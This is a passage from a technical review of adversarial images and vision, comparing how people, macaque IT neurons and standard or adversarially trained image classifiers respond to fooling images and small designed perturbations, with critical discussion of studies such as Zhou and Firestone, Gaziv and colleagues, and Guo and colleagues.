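An average also hides differences between images. If 60% of people matched the machine on five images and 4% did on the other 43, average agreement would still be about 10%. Dujmović and colleagues found a similarly lopsided pattern. The image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and most people chose that label. The "computer keyboard" has rows of repeated rectangles, which helped some people. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. (Zhou and Firestone's count implies only ten; the 21 presumably include images whose margin over chance was not statistically significant.) For three-quarters of the images in Experiment 3a, people's most common choice was not the machine's label.

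### Better wrong answers

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour and outline and then guessing among the rest. The model used earlier for the 52% result gives a rough check. With $n$ labels, agreement is $q + (1-q)/n$, where $q$ is now the fraction of trials on which a person recognises the machine's label. That makes $q$ 48% with two labels and 8% with 48. If people recognised a bagel in the blob, adding labels should change $q$ very little. Part of the drop may be due to the tedium of reading 48 labels, but elimination and guessing would also produce a drop.

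They tested this by changing the wrong answers. They took ten of the 48 images and gave each one four labels. One group of 100 people chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. For the other group, the experimenters replaced the random labels with wrong ones that fitted the picture, and agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

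This test is partly biased toward low agreement, because experimenters who look for labels that suit a picture as well as the machine's label does will usually find some, and agreement will then fall toward chance. But the network had all these labels available too, and it still gave "volcano" a probability above 99%. To the participants, the orange curve looked about as much like a lighter as like a volcano. So even where people and the network respond to the same feature, it is decisive only for the network.

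Changing the image while keeping the class had a similar effect. The 2015 work had produced several fooling images for each class. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five "penguins" looked most and least like a penguin, and did the same for nine other classes. They then showed the best and worst images to new participants alongside random wrong labels. Participants agreed with the network far more often than chance on the best images and less often than chance on the worst. The network was equally confident about both, so the features it had learned to use for a class only sometimes included the ones people look for.

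### Static that nobody could read

On close inspection, many of the static images in Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 4 have a small object-like shape near the middle. Dujmović and colleagues made new static by a different method, starting with random pixels and using gradients to adjust them until a network trained on ImageNet gave the target class a probability above 99%. Two hundred people saw three of these images at a time, along with five real photographs of the target class, and picked the image that best matched the photographs. They performed at chance on images designed on AlexNet and on those designed on ResNet-18, and no individual image was matched significantly more often than chance. People also performed at chance on static that the 2015 team had evolved to fool a network trained on handwritten digits.

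These results show that a network can be nearly certain about an image in which people find no clue to the network's label. They do not refute the knowable-noise conjecture, because it covers only images that fool many systems, and nobody had selected the new static for its ability to do that. Dujmović and colleagues came closer to testing the conjecture with 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way with high confidence. People chose the networks' label well above chance when the wrong labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the wrong labels were well matched.

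It is not surprising that participants preferred the well-matched labels, because the experimenters had based them on what 20 other people said the pictures looked like. The experimenters had also removed any image that plainly showed its target class, and those are the images on which people would have agreed most. The conjecture is only that such images tend to resemble their target, and the result with random labels supports that weak claim.

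### What a forced answer expresses

Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants did not really recognise bagels. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. People keep these two judgements apart, but a standard classifier has no way to report the difference. It computes a score $z_c$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

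Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they reflect only how the labels compare with one another. If "bagel" scores 12 points above each of the other 999 classes, its probability is 99.4%, even if all 1,000 labels fit poorly. A network's 99% confidence in "bagel" may therefore mean only that "bagel" fits better than the other labels. Reznik and colleagues make the related point that training teaches classifiers to tell objects apart, but not necessarily to tell objects from things that are not objects.

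This explains why the network gives a blob any label at all, but not why it favors "volcano" so overwhelmingly over "lighter". Gupta and colleagues gave their three networks something like a "none of these" answer by retraining them with fooling images as an extra class. On ResNet-50, this cut the static attack's median confidence from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the attack that lights up single pixels still reached 99.7% when allowed three times as many tries. So the problem comes at least partly from what the networks have learned, not just from the list of answers they can give.

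Forced answers can mislead about people too, because someone who names an altered digit correctly may still have noticed that it was altered. Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, gave 600 people unlimited time to look at such digits. Those who saw digits from a targeted attack that changes a few chosen pixels named 94.2% of them correctly, compared with 96.8% for unaltered digits. Yet when they compared an altered digit with its original, they rated the two as less alike the more the attack had changed, a difference that barely showed in how they named the digits.

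People may not need to know how a machine works to guess its answer. Average agreement with the machine was practically the same whether Zhou and Firestone asked people to think like a machine (10.1%) or simply to pick a label (10.0%). Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, mention earlier work in which people tended to assume that an AI system decides as they do. The participants asked to think like a machine probably picked the label that they thought suited the picture best and assumed the machine would choose it too.

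### Performance and competence

A year after the experiments, Firestone generalized the argument in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, even though they drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Firestone takes this to mean that they have the knowledge but are too clumsy to show it with their hands.

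Firestone proposes three ways to compare people and machines fairly. One is to give the machine human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their retinal blurring layer. Another is to give people the machine's limits, as the fixed lists of labels did. The third is to fit the task to each system. For example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but they fail abruptly once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Networks seemed to fail gradually, but they also failed abruptly when researchers tested them on patches chosen for networks.

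The retina example is weaker than Firestone thought, because the 2023 experiments left it doubtful that the layer helps, but the principle doesn't depend on it. We can't infer that two systems represent pictures differently just because they behave differently under unequal conditions. A difference that remains once the conditions are equal is stronger evidence. Firestone's example is a task in which people and machines judged whether two simple shapes were the same, with the same two answers to choose from. On one such problem people needed six examples, while the best convolutional network was still not reliably above chance after a million.

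By that standard, the volcano result is evidence of a real difference, because people and the network chose from the same labels. The distinction between performance and competence also limits what agreement can show, because people who eliminate labels by colour can match a network's answers without recognising objects the way it does.

The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that some images contain features, such as a colour or a repeated line, that count towards the same label for people and networks. This is transfer only in the weak sense described in the previous section. Neither paper shows that fooling images fool people, since participants who matched static to "robin" did not think it was a robin. They also don't test matched sensitivity, because fooling images have no perturbation budget to match. Button presses cannot show whether people and networks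 process these features in similar ways.

### Inside the scanner

Two groups looked for an answer in brain activity using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. For every pair of pictures, both groups calculated how much the pattern of activity in a brain region or network layer differed between the two. This produced a table of differences for each region or layer, which let them compare brains with networks even though the underlying signals are different in kind.

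Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned the brains of 14 people as they looked at 48 pictures of faces and objects. Each picture appeared clean, with perturbations from two white-box attacks on a convolutional network called VGG19, and with random noise. Both attacks were meant to make the network label the picture "gibbon". Han, Yoon and colleagues call the random noise a black-box attack, but it is closer to a control. Participants pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same category, living or non-living, as the one before. They were right 96.6% to 99.2% of the time, with no significant difference between versions.

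However, the task was very unlikely to show an effect, because half the pictures were human or animal faces, and a face that looked slightly more like a gibbon would still count as living.

The white-box perturbations strongly disrupted the last layers of VGG19, but differences in the brain were small across regions from the primary visual cortex to the fusiform gyrus, which lies in the human counterpart of IT cortex. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas may register adversarial noise and that later processing corrects for it. But their scans were very noisy. The brain's table for the clean pictures did not significantly match the network's, and it correlated slightly negatively with the brain's tables for the altered versions of the same pictures. With such a poor baseline, the study gives little support to any claim about correction.

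Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, set up a sharper contrast but scanned the brains of only three participants, one of them an author. They made two adversarial images from each of 40 photographs. The "interference" image was the photograph with slight noise added; people recognised it, but AlexNet misclassified it. The "noise" image looked meaningless to people, but AlexNet gave it the same label as the photograph with over 99% confidence. The scans covered the first four visual areas (V1 to V4) and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones.

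In every region and participant, the table for the photographs was more like the table for the interference images than the table for the noise images, which matches what people see. The similarity between the photograph and noise tables was above chance in only four of 15 tests.

In AlexNet's first seven layers, the noise images were no more similar to the photographs than the interference images were, despite the labels it gave them. They were more similar only in the eighth layer, which produces the labels. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a peculiarity of the network. It could also support Firestone, because AlexNet grouped the pictures roughly as the brain did for most of its depth, even though its labels did not reflect this. The tables are too coarse to show which reading is right, because they summarise thousands of units at once. A change that barely affects the overall pattern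 can still alter the combination of units that a label depends on.

A further test showed that the brain and AlexNet responded differently even before the network's last layer. The team built 120 models that predicted brain responses to the photographs from activity in AlexNet's layers. Of these, 113 also predicted responses to the interference images, but 111 failed on the noise images, which only AlexNet could label. The participants were judging whether each picture showed an animal. Nobody has reported scans of people trying to match such noise to a list of labels, the task on which Zhou and Firestone found agreement between people and machines.

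## Perturbations designed on adversarially trained networks and shown to people

The perturbations that researchers designed on standard networks swayed people, but rarely changed the name that an unhurried person gave to a picture. Wichmann and Geirhos believe that no small perturbation can do that on demand, and they call this belief the crocodile conjecture. Write $h(x)$ for the class a person gives to picture $x$. For the picture of bananas, $x_b$, the conjecture is that

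$$\text{no } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.01 \text{ gives } h(x_b+\delta) = \text{crocodile}$$

The bananas and the crocodile stand for an arbitrary picture and an arbitrary wrong class, so it is not entirely clear what would refute the conjecture. If the conjecture is only that an attacker cannot turn every picture into every class, then a single picture that can never be turned into some class makes it true. But Wichmann and Geirhos also state it as "no adversarial examples for humans", which one successful attack would refute. As a test, they would accept a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", with the altered bananas shown at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

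The main reason Wichmann and Geirhos give is that people recognise objects by shape, and tiny changes to pixel values can't move an object's outline very far. When a picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people nearly always answer "cat". Networks trained on ImageNet classified 57% to 83% of such pictures by texture, depending on the architecture. Wichmann and Geirhos don't count the 2018 experiment as a counterexample, because its brief display left people only about 75% accurate to begin with and its pairs of classes were closely related.

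### Four guides and nine categories

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (published as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*), measured how large a change to an image must be to alter the category people see. They designed the perturbations on a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions, with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Robust networks seemed promising for this purpose partly because perturbations designed on them had already altered the firing of macaque neurons.

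The photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. From each one, the experimenters made an untargeted adversarial example and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other categories. They concentrated on L2 budgets up to 30, because random noise of that size raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%.

The experimenters recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and the participant then chose among nine labelled buttons with no time limit. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. Mistakes on those revealed how often a person was answering at random, and the experimenters corrected for it. (The correction was small, since the average rate was 4.9%.)

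Untargeted perturbations of size 30 from the guide trained at a budget of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. Perturbations from the standard guide had almost no effect. Those from the guide trained at 1 were also much weaker, and those from the guide trained at 10 disrupted fewer answers than the budget-3 perturbations of the same size.

Targeted perturbations of the same size led people to choose the attacker's category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. As a control, the experimenters blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target category, keeping the change within the same limit. People's answers stayed at the baseline.

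The failure of the standard guide doesn't contradict the earlier experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. They attacked six networks together, and their side-by-side comparison could detect a bias far too weak to change what people call an object. Their 16-level perturbation from standard networks slightly biased people's choices between two pictures, whereas a robust network's perturbation, with an average change of about 20 levels, drew most answers to its target in a choice among nine categories.

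Gaziv and colleagues also tried less convenient starting points, all at a budget of 30:

| Starting picture | Answers in the target category |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs of the nine categories | 60% |
| Pictures of the same categories from a different distribution | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs, including ones from social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Noise may have scored high because it contains no object to compete with the new one, although the resulting pictures were unconvincing for some categories. The method also worked for new target categories such as koala and octopus, but less strongly. When the experimenters aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, people's answers tended to split between them.

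In the test described earlier, the disruption persisted at viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds, so it is not limited to the first pass of visual processing.

### Twice the perturbation

To compare people's sensitivity with a network's, Gaziv and colleagues needed a network that the perturbations had not been designed on. They used a second ResNet-50 with the same adversarial training but different random starting weights. People needed about twice the perturbation to reach the same disruption rate as this network. The gap between people and standard networks was far larger.

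This comes close to matched sensitivity. The second network had the same architecture and training pictures as the guide, so the perturbations should transfer to it more easily than to a brain. A guide that modelled people better might find smaller changes that work on them, so the true gap could be less than twofold. However, a robust network's sensitivity depends on the training budget its trainer chooses, and some budget was likely to bring a network near the human level. It was much less obvious that the same perturbations would then disturb both people and the network.

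### Why a resistant network makes a better guide

It may seem odd that the networks that are harder to fool produce the perturbations that work on people. The toy cats and dogs from the first section help to explain it. Ordinary cats have shape +1 and texture +0.1, and ordinary dogs have the opposite values. Suppose a standard network answers "cat" whenever

$$\text{shape} + 20 \times \text{texture} > 0$$

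The quickest way to lower an image's "cat" score is to change its texture 20 times as much as its shape. An attacker therefore puts nearly all of the allowed change into texture, and a person who recognizes cats by shape notices little.

Now train the network adversarially with an L∞ budget of 0.2. Let $a$ be the weight on shape and $b$ the weight on texture, neither of them negative. The worst attack lowers a cat's shape to 0.8 and its texture to −0.1, which leaves a score of

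$$0.8a - 0.1b$$

Relying on texture now worsens the worst case, so training pushes $b$ to zero. Fooling the resulting network takes a much larger change, but that change must alter shape, which people also rely on.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general version of this argument. Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static. The few that resemble real photographs form what researchers call the data manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, while moving off it adds patterns that no photograph would contain. The network's gradient $g$ can be split into a part along the surface, $g_{\parallel}$, and a part pointing off it, $g_{\perp}$. To a first approximation, a small step of length $r$ changes the network's output by at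 most

$$r\|g_{\parallel}\| \text{ along the surface} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r\|g_{\perp}\| \text{ off it}$$

If the network is more stable off the surface than along it, $g_{\perp}$ must be the smaller part of the gradient. Following the gradient then leads mostly towards other plausible pictures. Srinivas and Bordt confirmed that adversarially trained networks are stable in this way. They also found that a network can be too robust as well as not robust enough, which would fit why the guide trained at 3 worked better than those trained at 1 and 10. But they judged gradients by their similarity to those of image-generating models, and didn't test people.

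An experiment in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) tested the two kinds of movement separately, by restricting attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures to changes either along an approximation of the surface or off it. Attacks along the surface altered the pictures in visually meaningful ways, such as making a plane look more like a bird, but they needed larger perturbations than attacks off it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) applies the idea to explaining a classifier's decisions, using separate robust networks to measure which changes to a picture are meaningful.

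A robust network's gradient therefore tends to follow features of real pictures. But people may weigh those features differently than the network does, and Reznik and colleagues found pictures on which robust networks predicted people's answers no better than chance.

### Whether the picture still shows a dog

One objection to this explanation is that if the attack moves a picture of a dog towards plausible pictures of crabs, people who answer "crab" may be right.

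The size of a perturbation alone doesn't determine whether people can see it or whether it changes what a picture shows. An L2 norm of 30 is less than a quarter of 130, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, but it allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels, which is easy to see. Even smaller changes can alter what a picture shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball with a strawberry. A change with an L2 norm of 23.2 removes the ball, while a different change with a norm of 24.3 is almost invisible. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that any collection of pictures containing small objects will have cases where a small change removes an object, because covering a small object takes little change.

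People's tolerance of random noise is also weak evidence that a picture still shows the same thing after a designed perturbation of the same size. Random noise of norm 30 is spread over 150,528 directions, so its typical size along any one of them is only 30/√150,528, or about 0.08. A designed perturbation puts all 30 into a single direction, so equal norms are no reason to expect similar effects.

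The blending control is more informative. Adding part of a real crab photograph didn't make people see a crab, so the perturbation budget is too small for just any crab image to work. It may still be large enough for a sketch of a crab that needs only small changes because it reuses the dog's outlines.

Elsayed and colleagues treat the answer an unhurried viewer would give as the correct one. By that standard, the results for longer viewing are evidence against calling these answers mistakes. If people still don't report a dog after 800 milliseconds, it is less clear that "dog" is the right answer. But nobody in this experiment had unlimited time with the picture, so the standard was never fully applied.

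In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to count such cases among the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their robust network. Three members of the research team classified these pictures at their own pace, then classified the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures.

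The study estimates that people would correctly name 90.46% of the whole attacked set. This assumes that they would correctly name all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, which nobody checked. The estimate implies that the three raters averaged about 64% on the pictures they saw. It is rough because there were so few raters.

The researchers treated GPT-4 as a fourth rater when deciding which pictures no longer fitted their labels. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. On about 280 of these (39%), the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The remaining invalid pictures showed no clear object.

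Bartoldson and colleagues present some of these pictures as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception", but also argue that benchmarks should exclude them because their labels have become wrong. The raters' answers are compatible with both descriptions. The attack fooled people if the label records what was in front of the camera, but changed the correct answer if the label records what a viewer can find in the picture. Treating the correct answer as changed makes more sense for scoring networks, since a network shouldn't be penalised for agreeing with the people who look at the picture. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

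At a budget of 30, many of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures probably do show the new category, at least in part. That weakens the claim that people were fooled, but not the evidence of transfer, because the same small change led both the network and people to the same new answer. It also means that pictures of different things are much closer together than people's tolerance of noise would suggest.

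Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using pictures that have no single correct class. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated handwritten digits near the borders between a network's classes to manipulate people's judgements. People first judged whether each image was a digit, so that the experimenters could discard those that weren't.

### What remains of the conjecture

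The results of Gaziv and colleagues do not refute the crocodile conjecture in its exact form. The conjecture's L∞ budget of 0.01 allows an L2 norm of at most 0.01 × 388, or 3.9, and their main results used a budget nearly eight times as large. They also report the smallest budget at which more than 10% of answers went to the target category. It was 9 for the guide trained at 3 and 11 for the guide trained at 10, while the other two guides did not reach that level within a budget of 30. So at the size the conjecture allows, even the best guide drew less than 10% of answers to the target category.

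The attacker also could not make people choose any category it wanted. Even at a budget of 30, 40% of the answers were not the target category. All nine categories were animals, so the experiment did not test whether people could be pushed towards other kinds of object, such as bananas. Gaziv and colleagues accept that some categories may be unreachable from a given picture within the budget.

The argument from shape has fared less well. A change of 1% per pixel value may be too small to redraw an outline convincingly, but a root-mean-square change of about 8% is often enough when a robust network chooses where to put it. The conjecture now depends heavily on its exact budget, and Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on people's sensitivity because their guides are imperfect models of human vision. (There is some effect even inside the conjecture's budget: the 2-level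 perturbations that produced a 52% lean changed each value by at most 0.008. They just didn't change what people called the picture.)

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a theorem that could apply to people but doesn't refute the conjecture. For any classifier of n-by-n pictures, and for all but one of its classes, a perturbation can change the answer on nearly every picture in the class. In the L2 norm, the size needed grows no faster than the square root of n, while the greatest distance between two pictures grows in proportion to n. A person making forced choices could count as such a classifier. But the theorem covers all possible pictures, nearly all of which look like static, and it doesn't show that an attacker can choose the new class. In the L∞ norm, its bound is a constant that doesn't shrink for larger pictures, so it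 gives no reason to expect success at 0.01.

People are still much harder to fool than standard networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes networks as "nowhere near as robust as human vision", then qualifies this as meaning at least that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. The qualification matters because nobody can run a white-box attack on a person. Even the qualified claim has an exception, since large perturbations designed on robust networks can fool people.

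### Perturbations towards the right answer

The dispute over the true class disappears if the perturbation strengthens the category that the picture already shows. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used a robust ResNet-50 to do this. Where $z_y$ is the network's score for the correct class before it converts scores to probabilities, they looked for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; z_y(x+\delta)$$

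Sixty-two people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. They named 75% of the original pictures correctly and 84% of those enhanced with a perturbation budget of 20. Three ordinary methods of improving contrast or lighting did not significantly change accuracy, even though they changed the pixels more. The network's score for a picture's correct class also helped predict whether people would name it correctly.

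Talbot and colleagues then tested whether such perturbations could help beginners learn to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. Each person practised on 128 pictures with feedback. The enhancement began at a budget of 8, halved after every 16 pictures, and disappeared for the last 32. The pictures also started easy and became harder, as measured by the network's score. A control group practised on randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. Everyone was then tested on 40 new, unaltered pictures.

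Accuracy on this test was 60% for moths, compared with 47% in the control group, and 47% for skin lesions, compared with 38%. The paper's headline gains of 33% to 72% are increases in the margin above chance across all three tasks. Practice also took 20% to 23% less time.

The perturbations were responsible for only part of this. People scored 58% on moths and 45% on skin lesions with enhancement alone, and the same with easier, unenhanced pictures shown in shuffled order. Combining the two did not significantly improve accuracy further.

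Still, enhancement alone helped, even though the test pictures were unaltered, so the learners must have picked up something that also distinguishes the categories in ordinary pictures, such as the spots on one moth's wings, which the perturbations enlarged. This is good evidence that a robust network's perturbations contain real information about a category, and makes it more plausible that a large perturbation towards "crab" adds some features of a crab to the picture.

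The information can be misleading, however. When the perturbations were allowed to be large, harmless moles all looked like smooth, uniform blobs, which made them easier to tell from melanoma but hid much of their natural variety. The network was also trained mostly on pictures of pale skin, so people who learn from its images might learn how melanoma looks on pale skin and miss it on darker skin.

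## Attacks on the visual cortex of macaques

When a person answers "crab" to an altered picture of a dog, researchers can't tell from the answer where in the visual system the perturbation had its effect. Macaques have much the same visual pathway as people, and neuroscientists can record from neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex while it looks at pictures. They can then design a perturbation of the picture to change those neurons' firing and measure how much it changes.

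Recording also makes a better attack possible, because experimenters can fit a network to one particular brain and attack that network. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, call this a grey-box attack, because the attacker knows which pictures the monkey saw and how a few neurons responded, but not how the brain is wired.

### Human faces that resemble monkeys

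Yuan and colleagues began with 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey's IT cortex. They recorded the neurons' responses to a few thousand pictures of objects and fitted a model to them. In this model, a standard ResNet-101 computes features of the picture, and a weighted sum of those features predicts each neuron's response. The experimenters then altered photographs of 40 human faces until the predicted responses resembled the neurons' average response to monkey faces. With $M(x)$ for the 22 predicted responses and $P$ for that average, they looked for

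$$\min_{\delta} \; \|M(x+\delta) - P\|_2^2 + V(x+\delta)$$

The term $V$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine static.

The strongest perturbations had a mean squared error of 100, compared with an average of 7,000 between unaltered human and monkey faces. Squaring the errors exaggerates this gap. The root-mean-square change was 10 levels, about an eighth of the typical difference between a human and a monkey face. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an L2 norm of about 15.

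The experimenters showed the altered faces to three monkeys while recording from face-selective regions of IT cortex. For each monkey, they trained a simple classifier to tell unaltered human faces from monkey faces using the neurons' responses. In the monkey whose neurons they had modelled, this classifier misclassified 2.6% of unaltered human faces as monkey faces, but 32% of the most strongly altered ones. The other two monkeys gave similar results, so the attack transferred between brains. A separate classifier still classified 98% of the altered pictures as faces, so the perturbations had not just made the faces unrecognisable.

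Perturbations of the same size made in other ways were much less effective in the first monkey. Random noise succeeded on 3% of faces and blending in a monkey face on 7%. An attack on ResNet-101 without the neural data never succeeded. According to the paper's formulas, this attack also lacked the smoothness term $V$, so it may have failed partly because it produced fine static that neurons don't respond to, and not only because it lacked the neural data.

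### The same faces as a test of behaviour

Two more monkeys learned to touch one button for a human face and another for a monkey face, and reached about 95% accuracy. The experimenters then added altered faces, which made up one picture in 20. Each picture stayed on the screen for one second. The experimenters rewarded responses to altered faces at random, so the monkeys could not learn the expected answer. People did a similar task online.

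| Observer | Basis of the classification | Most strongly altered human faces classified as monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey P (the modelled one) | Recorded neurons | 32% |
| Monkey R | Recorded neurons | 35% |
| Monkey B1 | Recorded neurons | 38% |
| Monkey B5 | Its own choices | 56% |
| Monkey O | Its own choices | 46% |
| People | Their own choices | 24% |

The two monkeys' results are close to 50%, the score a monkey would also get by guessing whenever a face looked odd. The reverse attack makes guessing a less likely explanation. When the experimenters altered monkey faces to look human, monkey O chose "human" only 22% of the time, though these faces presumably looked odd too. With control perturbations of the same size, the results were 8% and 11%.

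The 24% for people compares with 3% for unaltered faces and 2% to 6% for the controls. But only four people saw the faces at each strength, so the 24% is based on at most 160 answers.

Yuan and colleagues also tried adversarial training on a monkey. For a month, monkey O practised on altered faces and earned rewards for choosing the original category. The attack's success rate on new altered faces fell from 48% to 27% in a week and to 10% by the end of the month. The reverse attack's success rate fell from 23% to 7%, so the monkey had not just learned to press "human" for any face that looked altered. But all the test faces were made with the original model, which was fitted to another monkey's neurons. The experimenters did not refit the model to the trained monkey and attack again.

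A revised version of the paper, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, is more cautious. It leaves out the monkeys' behaviour and uses larger perturbations, with root-mean-square changes of 14 to 28 levels. Its control is also stricter, because it blends each face with the closest picture of the target category instead of a random one. The altered pictures did not always outperform this control, and they worked less well than the model predicted. The model also looks weaker, with a correlation of 0.4 between predicted and real responses, compared with 0.70 in the first version. It therefore seems more certain that a modest change to a face can alter a monkey's answer than that finding such a change requires a model of neurons.

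### Six days of attacks on one monkey

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used much smaller perturbations, mostly with L2 budgets of 10 or less. They wanted to know the most that a perturbation of a given size could change a neuron's response, and whether the responses of units in a network would change as much.

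An electrode usually picks up several neurons near its tip, so they measured sites rather than single neurons. Write $r_i(x)$ for the response of site $i$ to picture $x$. Its sensitivity at budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change that any allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over pictures:

$$s_i(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)| \Big]$$

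A brain site responds in spikes per second and a network unit in arbitrary numbers, so the two can't be compared directly. Guo and colleagues divided each sensitivity by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the site's responses to many different unaltered photographs:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{s_i(\epsilon)}{\sigma_i}$$

A normalised adversarial sensitivity of 1 means that the worst small perturbation to a photograph changes the response about as much as switching to an unrelated photograph typically does.

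To search for the worst perturbations, the experimenters took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, added an output for each of 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex, and improved this model over six days. Each day had the same steps:

1. They took a new batch of ImageNet photographs and attacked the model of each site, once to raise its response and once to lower it. They kept whichever perturbation had the larger predicted effect.
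2. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs in random order for about five hours. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey, and the monkey only had to keep its gaze still.
3. They retrained the whole model on the recorded responses and used it to design the next day's attacks.

On the first day, the model's connections to the sites were random, so it had no information about them. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold. The final perturbations changed the sites' responses much more than random noise or blending did. Guo and colleagues think this explains why neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are to small changes. An original and its altered version appeared about 25 minutes apart on average, so recent exposure to a nearly identical picture is unlikely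 to have weakened the neurons' responses.

The measured sensitivity is a lower bound on the true one, because sensitivity is defined as the largest possible change, and the perturbations that the experimenters tried may not have produced it. A better model would produce stronger attacks.

Noise could still have pushed the measurement above the true value. Suppose a perturbation does nothing, but the site happens to fire 20 spikes for the original and 24 for the altered picture. The absolute difference is 4, and it would also be 4 if the counts were the other way round, so averaging absolute differences makes an insensitive site look sensitive. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues used the previous day's model to predict whether each perturbation would raise or lower the response. With $\Delta_{ij}$ for the measured change at site $i$ on picture $j$, and $\hat{\Delta}_{ij}$ for the predicted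 one, they averaged

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \operatorname{sign}(\hat{\Delta}_{ij}) \, \Delta_{ij}$$

Random changes now count as positive about as often as negative and cancel out. A wrong prediction makes the estimate too low, so the bound still holds.

### As sensitive as a robust network

The 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, which fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, even though the attacks on the networks were much stronger than those on the brain. The network units came from the layer just before the final classification, which Guo and colleagues treat as the rough counterpart of IT cortex. They could run white-box attacks on these units, and they kept the best result from 100 starting points.

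Both robust networks were trained with an L2 budget of 3, so the result doesn't cover robust networks in general. It does show that existing training methods can produce a network whose units are at least as stable as these sites. All 21 sites responded more strongly as the budget rose from 1 to 10, but they were apparently all in one animal.

An L2 budget of 1 is very small, since turning a single black pixel white takes a norm of √3, or 1.73. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical. With perturbations of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right 97.4% of the time when the two pictures were of different things, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

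Guo and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation could override a site's preferences. Neuroscientists have long described IT neurons by what they respond to most strongly, such as faces or hands. For 17 sites, the experimenters identified the ImageNet categories that drew the strongest and weakest responses, then altered pictures from the weakest category to raise the response. One site, for example, responded most to pressure gauges and very little to dogs. With a perturbation budget of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the categories that drew the strongest responses.

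The paper gives two figures for the budget needed to match the favourite category. The main text gives an average of slightly over 2.5, while a figure caption gives an average of 4.0 ± 1.6 and lists 2.5 as the value for the example site. The caption is probably more reliable because it separates the example from the average. With either figure, the root-mean-square change is under 3 levels. The altered dogs didn't look like pressure gauges even at a budget of 10, so the site wasn't responding to a picture of its favourite object.

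### Whether fragile neurons mean fragile perception

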